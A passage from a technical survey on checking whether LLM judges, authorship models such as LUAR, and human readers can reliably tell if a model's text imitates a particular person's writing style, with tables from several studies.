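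*Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* examined how imitation changes when a model sees a less revealing user history. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote one tweet for each of 250 Twitter users, working from the user's earlier tweets. It then repeated the task with neutralised versions of the earlier tweets, which left out personal details and cultural references and turned slang into formal prose. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each judged whether Claude's tweet or the user's real one was more personalised. The table shows how often they chose Claude's.

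| Judge | Original history | Neutralised history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42.6% | 22.4% |
| Average | 49.7% | 13.0% |

The paper describes Claude's tweets as nearly indistinguishable from the real ones when Claude had the original history, because the two judges' average was close to 50%. But one judge preferred Claude's tweets and the other preferred the real ones. They agreed on only 53% of the pairs, and judges choosing independently at the same rates would have agreed on about 49%. With neutralised histories, both judges usually preferred the real tweets and agreed on 77% of the pairs, against about 76% by chance. They therefore hardly agreed, beyond chance, on which of Claude's tweets were convincing.

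GPT-4.1 chose Claude's tweets more often than Gemini did with the original histories and much less often with the neutralised ones, so neither judge was consistently more lenient. A researcher using only one judge would have estimated that neutralising the histories lowered Claude's selection rate by 53 points with GPT-4.1 or 20 points with Gemini.

The study also lacked two of the controls described above. The judges had to answer "(Para)" for Claude's tweet or "(GT)" for the real one, and GPT-4.1 referred to the "ground truth" in some of its explanations, so the judges knew which was which. With the original histories, the judges saw the same earlier tweets as Claude, so copied phrases could have helped Claude. The labels can't easily explain the whole drop, because they were the same in both conditions. In a small test with options marked only A and B, 5 of 15 people chose the machine's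 reply when it was based on the original history, and none did when it was based on the neutralised one.

Neutralising the histories reduced the share with slang or informal language from 98.8% to zero, but 48.4% still contained details of the user's personal life, down from 81.6%. These figures are based on details that a reviewer flagged and don't measure whether someone could still identify the users. Because the procedure removed personal content and style together, the results also can't show how much each contributed to the imitations.

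Rewriting the judge's samples in a neutral style would defeat the purpose of a style test. If the judge saw Dan's emails in formal prose, it would probably prefer the stiff draft to the one that sounds like him. Replacing only names and private facts would interfere less with the test, but anyone who knows Dan's habits might still recognise him.

A summary of the user's history reveals less than the full history. *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* found that the summary worked about as well. But taste in podcasts is easier to summarise than how a person uses punctuation, and Habib and colleagues' models did worse with descriptions of a person's style than with samples of their writing.

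Showing the judge only the relevant part of a history has a drawback too. The judges tested by Liu and colleagues rejected 24.0% of correct responses when they saw only the relevant turns of a conversation, compared with 12.5% when they saw the whole conversation with those turns highlighted. A researcher who trims Dan's emails to protect his privacy therefore needs to test the judge again on the trimmed version.

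## Authorship models and human readers as checks on the judge

Swapping samples or hiding names can show that a judge relies on the wrong cue, but a judge that passes those tests may still misjudge style. Researchers therefore also check judges against sources with different weaknesses, mostly human readers and models trained to recognise authors.

### How LUAR learns to recognise authors

Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021) introduced LUAR in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*. They trained it on comments by a million Reddit users. At each step, the model reads 256 small collections of comments, two by each of 128 users, and turns each collection into a list of 512 numbers. Take one collection, and let s be its cosine similarity to the other collection by the same user. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be its similarities to the 254 collections by other users. Training increases

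log( exp(s/τ) / [exp(s/τ) + Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)] )

where τ is 0.01. The fraction gets close to 1 when s is larger than all the other similarities, and the small τ makes slight differences matter. Suppose there are only two other users, with similarities of 0.69 and 0.65. If s is 0.70, the fraction is 0.73. If training raises s to 0.72, the fraction rises to 0.95.

This formula doesn't refer to style, so the model benefits from any cue that recurs in a user's comments, including a favourite subject. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023), which studied the same model, says there is no guarantee that what the model learns is exclusively stylistic.

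Reddit users write about many things, so topic is less useful for identifying them, which probably helps LUAR with other kinds of text. The Reddit model placed the right Amazon reviewer among its top eight candidates 69% of the time, compared with 83% for a model trained on Amazon reviews. On Reddit, the Amazon model placed the right author among its top eight 24% of the time, compared with 66% for the Reddit model. Rivera Soto and colleagues conclude that such models are not universal. Researchers should therefore test LUAR on the kind of text they are studying, as Baumler and colleagues did. They chose it because it was the best embedding at identifying their participants from unassisted writing.

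### A floor and a ceiling for the scores

A LUAR similarity of 0.5 means little by itself. Sawant established two reference points by comparing pairs of sets, each containing five real blog posts. The average similarity was 0.756 for pairs by the same blogger (the ceiling) and 0.626 for pairs by different bloggers (the floor). LUAR separated same-blogger pairs from different-blogger pairs well, with an AUC of 0.96, but the AUC fell to 0.76 for single posts.

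These reference points don't carry over to other studies. Sawant's floor dropped to 0.398 with single posts. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* found that the best cutoff between same-author and different-author reviews was a cosine distance of 0.265 with one version of LUAR and 0.200 with a version trained on other Reddit data.

The table shows how PersonalBench's four methods scored. The last column compares how often two sets of texts use 60 common function words, a traditional measure of style.

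| Text | LUAR similarity | Function-word similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, unpersonalised | 0.484 | 0.741 |
| Generated from five posts | 0.508 | 0.749 |
| Generated from a profile | 0.502 | 0.761 |
| Generated with contrasting authors | 0.494 | 0.752 |
| Real, same author (ceiling) | 0.756 | 0.742 |
| Real, different author (floor) | 0.626 | 0.695 |

All four methods scored below the LUAR floor, which means that, by this measure, posts written to imitate a blogger were on average less like that blogger's writing than a random stranger's post was. The methods differed by at most 0.024, and each average is uncertain by about ±0.02, so LUAR doesn't show the large lead that the profile method had on the judge's checklist. The function-word measure can't show how well a method imitates a blogger, because even unpersonalised posts scored about as high on it as the bloggers' own.

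Across the 1,000 generated posts, LUAR scores had almost no correlation with the judge's trait scores (r = 0.013, with an uncertainty range of −0.049 to 0.075). Sawant takes this as evidence that the two measure different things. Noise may partly explain the low correlation, since LUAR is much less reliable on single posts and the judge's trait list changed from run to run. But the two measures also disagree about the profile method when scores are averaged over each method's 250 posts, where noise matters less.

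### Whether LUAR only detects machine text

The low scores might mean only that LUAR can detect machine-written text, even though it was trained on none. *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations* (2024) found that style embeddings trained without machine text beat every other method it tested at identifying text by a particular language model.

Sawant answers that LUAR could also distinguish generated posts by the blogger they were meant to imitate, which a pure machine detector could not do. Posts imitating the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.932, compared with 0.858 for posts imitating different bloggers, and the AUC was 0.918.

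This shows that LUAR responds to more than whether a machine wrote the text. But machine phrasing could still lower the scores for all comparisons between generated and real text by a similar amount, pushing them below the floor without hiding the differences between targets.

Shared subject matter may also explain much of the 0.918. Sawant reports scores for sets of five posts, and each method wrote only five posts per blogger. Two generated sets for the same blogger therefore probably came from different methods working from the same five summaries, so they would have covered the same topics.

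The generated posts had an average similarity of 0.497 to the right blogger's real posts and 0.459 to other bloggers' posts. Machine phrasing should lower both figures, so the difference of 0.038 is a fairer measure of imitation. It is 29% of the 0.130 gap between the floor and the ceiling. Even this probably overstates the imitation, because the 0.497 includes the unpersonalised posts, which scored 0.484 with no information about the blogger except what to write about.

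Baumler and colleagues provide better evidence that LUAR detects individual style. When participants edited machine drafts, the drafts' similarity to the participant's own unassisted writing rose more than their similarity to other participants' writing. If the edits had only made the drafts sound more human, both should have risen about equally. Topic is an unlikely explanation, because participants wrote their unassisted texts for different tasks.

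Nobody has measured how much of the shortfall in PersonalBench comes from machine phrasing. One way to measure it would be to have strangers write posts from the same summaries. The LUAR scores of those posts would give a floor for strangers writing on the blogger's subjects, in the same format as the generated posts.

### Four evaluators and four genres

Wang and colleagues used four evaluators to check imitations of 400 people's writing. An attribution model, trained on real texts by the same people, lists the five most likely authors of an imitation. A verification model predicts whether an imitation and the real text it was based on have the same author. A style-feature model builds a profile of each person from features such as word categories and sentence patterns, then checks whether a text is closer to that person's profile than to other people's. The fourth, GPTZero, is a commercial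 AI-text detector.

All four did fairly well on real texts:

| Genre | Attribution (top five) | Verification | Style features | Rated human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 94.9% | 89.2% | 69.1% | 100% |
| Emails | 79.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% | 99.2% |
| Reddit | 89.7% | 87.7% | 73.8% | 100% |
| Blogs | 95.5% | 91.4% | 81.9% | 99.5% |

The next table shows how often three of the evaluators accepted texts by Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model received a summary of what to write and either zero or five samples of the person's writing.

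| Genre | Attribution, none | Attribution, five | Verification, none | Verification, five | Rated human, none | Rated human, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 87.7% | 92.2% | 93.9% | 97.4% | 0.4% | 20.5% |
| Emails | 28.9% | 59.6% | 86.0% | 96.4% | 1.9% | 54.3% |
| Reddit | 19.1% | 35.6% | 53.3% | 65.9% | 1.2% | 20.8% |
| Blogs | 19.6% | 44.3% | 10.4% | 21.3% | 0.8% | 18.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can approximate a person's style in structured genres such as news and email but struggle with blogs and forums. Their results for models given no writing samples cast doubt on the claim about structured genres. The verification model accepted 94% of news articles by a model that had never seen the journalist's work, so the 97% it accepted when the model had samples is weak evidence of imitation. It may have been recognizing subject matter, since journalists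 tend to cover distinct subjects and every imitation had the same content as the real article. Samples raised attribution by about 31 points for emails and 25 for blogs, but by only 4 for news.

The evaluators also disagreed. In a follow-up test with three generators, the style-feature model matched blog imitations with the right person 82.7% of the time, about as often as it matched real posts, but the verification model accepted only 19.4% of them. Choosing samples of about the same length as the target text raised the share of Reddit imitations that GPTZero rated human from 10.9% to 51.5%, but lowered their style-feature score from 71.8% to 56.6%.

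Combining classifiers helps only if they make different mistakes, as with the metric ensembles described earlier. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) scores imitations with six attribution classifiers and uses an LLM judge only for content and fluency. But four of the six are built with the paper's own EDITORS technique, so they may miss the same features of style as the imitation method they are checking.

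### A forensic test of imitation

Courts need to know how strongly a text points to one author, so *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* reports likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if two texts have the same author, divided by its probability if they have different authors. If a similarity score occurs in 2% of same-author pairs and 20% of different-author pairs, the ratio is 0.1. A ratio below 1 has a negative logarithm and favours different authors.

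GPT-4o rewrote a stranger's text in the style of each target author, using that author's real emails, text messages or tweets as examples. The four prompts ranged from a one-sentence instruction to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and voted on them. Six authorship verification methods then compared the rewrites with the target authors' real writing. Nearly all the average scores indicated different authors, and no prompt was consistently better than the others.

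This seems to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose verification model accepted 96% of GPT-4o's emails, which were also based on Enron messages. The forensic paper points out that their model was custom-built, while its own methods are established. The difference is probably also due to content, because Wang and colleagues compared each imitation with a real email that said the same thing, whereas the forensic imitations took their content from someone else. A style judge that compares a draft with the user's real reply is also comparing texts with similar content, so it may be lenient too.

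The forensic test is also relevant to the objection to LUAR. LUAR rejected imitated emails 69% more often than it rejected real emails by other people. The imitations had a more varied vocabulary than the emails of the people they imitated, who repeat favourite words and phrases. The paper suggests that LUAR and a similar model, STAR, may partly be detecting AI text.

However, machine phrasing wasn't the only reason the imitations failed. LambdaG, a method that compares grammatical patterns after masking the content words, also rejected most of them. It was slightly worse at rejecting imitations than at rejecting writing by real strangers, so machine phrasing didn't help it. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and the result may not hold for newer models or for models trained on the target's writing.

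### Using word probabilities instead of a verdict

In the probability method by Miralles-González and colleagues, mentioned earlier, a model first rewrites both texts in a neutral style. Dan's "friday's fine, will bring the new numbers" might become "Friday is suitable. I will bring the updated figures." A second model then sees one text in both versions, as an example of how to turn neutral prose into this writer's style, followed by the neutral version of the other text. The score is the average log-probability that it gives to the real wording of the other text:

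OSST(t₂ | t₁) = log P(t₂ | N(t₂); t₁, N(t₁))

Here t₁ is the example, t₂ is the other text and N marks a neutral version. The neutral version already supplies the content, so a useful example mainly has to supply the style.

Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the researchers subtract a baseline calculated with unrelated texts as the example. If the average log-probability of Dan's email is −1.6 after another email by Dan and −1.9 after unrelated emails, the corrected score is 0.3. A higher score suggests the same author. They calculate the score in both directions and average the results.

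This method had an average F1 score of 74.9 on 11 sets of verification tasks when it used a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. LUAR scored about 70, and PromptAV, which prompted a Mistral model of the same size for a verdict, scored 57.3. The method did better with larger models, scoring 67.4 at one billion parameters and 71.9 at eight billion.

Part of the advantage over prompting may come from calibration. The researchers used 2,000 labelled examples to set the cutoff for the probability method and the embeddings, and took the unrelated texts from the same collections as the test texts. The prompted judge had neither kind of help.

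The tests used only human writing. Language models can easily predict generic machine prose regardless of which example precedes it. The baseline should correct for this, but the method needs to be tested on imitations before anyone relies on it to check a style judge.

### Expert and general readers

Researchers often validate a judge by measuring its agreement with people, but people can disagree about style as much as the evaluators do. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, 28 writers from leading creative-writing programmes imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same from identical instructions, which included 20 excerpts by the author being imitated. Readers saw an original passage and chose the imitation that better captured its style, without knowing which one a machine had written.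 The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

The paper reports the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and numbers below 1 favour the human writer. The ratio was 0.16 for the trained readers and 1.06 for the general readers. It is the odds of choosing the machine's passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one, which equals (p/(1 − p))² if p is the probability of choosing the machine's. A ratio of 0.16 therefore corresponds to choosing the machine's passage about 29% of the time, and 1.06 to about 51%. The paper calls the first result a sixfold preference for human writing, which sounds stronger than choosing it 71% of the time.

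Trained readers also agreed with one another much more than general readers did, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58 against 0.10 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The general readers' agreement was so close to chance that their judgments of these passages would be a poor standard for testing a judge.

Training may not be the only reason for the difference. Trained readers earned $100 for every ten comparisons, while general readers earned about $15 an hour and may have read less closely as a result. Trained readers were also choosing between a machine's writing and that of their peers, whose tastes they may share.

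The trained readers may also have been detecting machine-written text. The higher a passage scored on Pangram, an AI detector, the less often they chose it as the closer imitation, while the score had much less effect on general readers' choices. An expert who rejects a passage because it is full of clichés may be right that it doesn't sound like the author, but the same objection would apply whoever the author was. LUAR has a similar weakness.

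The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Pangram flagged 3% of the new passages as machine-written, compared with 97% of the earlier ones. Both groups now preferred the machine-written passages, with trained readers choosing them for style 74% of the time and general readers 80%. The choice of readers therefore mattered most when the imitations still contained obvious machine phrasing, as most prompted drafts do. Running the new passages through LUAR would help settle the objection above, because they are machine-written but show few detectable signs of it.

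### Writers as judges of their own style

In the editing study by Baumler and colleagues, participants rated their edited drafts about as highly as the texts they had written alone for how well each captured their own style (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of −0.17 to 0.19). But when measured with the authorship model LUAR, the edited drafts were closer to machine text than to the participant's own unassisted writing, by 1.43 standard deviations.

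The participants may have been right despite LUAR's result. One model's texts are very similar to one another, while a person's wedding vows and apology letter may differ greatly, so even a well-edited draft could be closer to the model's texts than to the person's own. The researchers had only two unassisted texts per person and acknowledge that they may have underestimated how well the edited drafts captured each person's style.

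The participants' ratings also have weaknesses. People who have just edited a text may feel that it is theirs because of the effort they put in, and these participants weren't going to send their texts to anyone. Still, 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future when personal style mattered, so the remaining machine phrasing evidently didn't bother most of them.

### Author, expert or classifier

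The right standard depends on what the researcher wants to claim. If the claim is that Dan will be happy to send the drafts, Dan is the authority, even if a classifier finds machine phrasing in a draft he likes. If the claim is that the drafts are indistinguishable from his emails, his approval is weak evidence, because he may overlook differences that other people would notice.

The best human judges of that claim may be colleagues who read Dan's emails every day, such as Priya. Baumler et al. did not test how recipients would react to the edited texts. Creative-writing graduates are a sensible choice for literary style, but they have no special knowledge of Dan. None of these readers should know which texts a machine wrote, because labels sway people as well as models.

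A language model told to play the user is a poor substitute for any of these people. Gröner and Chiou compared 30 people with participants simulated by GPT-4o, all editing summaries for a particular audience. When the audience was children, the simulated editors' texts averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words), while the people's averaged 88. Both of the study's methods for learning a user's preferences beat the unpersonalised baseline after one round with simulated editors. With people, only one method improved over the session, and the researchers suspected that tired participants were just cutting sentences.

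A clear advantage of classifiers is that researchers can measure their accuracy on real emails without relying on anyone's taste, because whether Dan wrote an email is a matter of fact. Researchers can give human readers and the LLM judge the same test by asking them to tell Dan's emails from those of a colleague who writes about the same things. A human reader or LLM judge that fails the test has little authority on whether a draft sounds like Dan.

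Passing is not enough, though, because LUAR passes on real blog posts, but its verdicts on generated ones are still in doubt. It is safest to report each standard separately. If Dan and Priya accept a draft that LUAR rejects, machine phrasing is a likely reason, and averaging the three verdicts would hide it.
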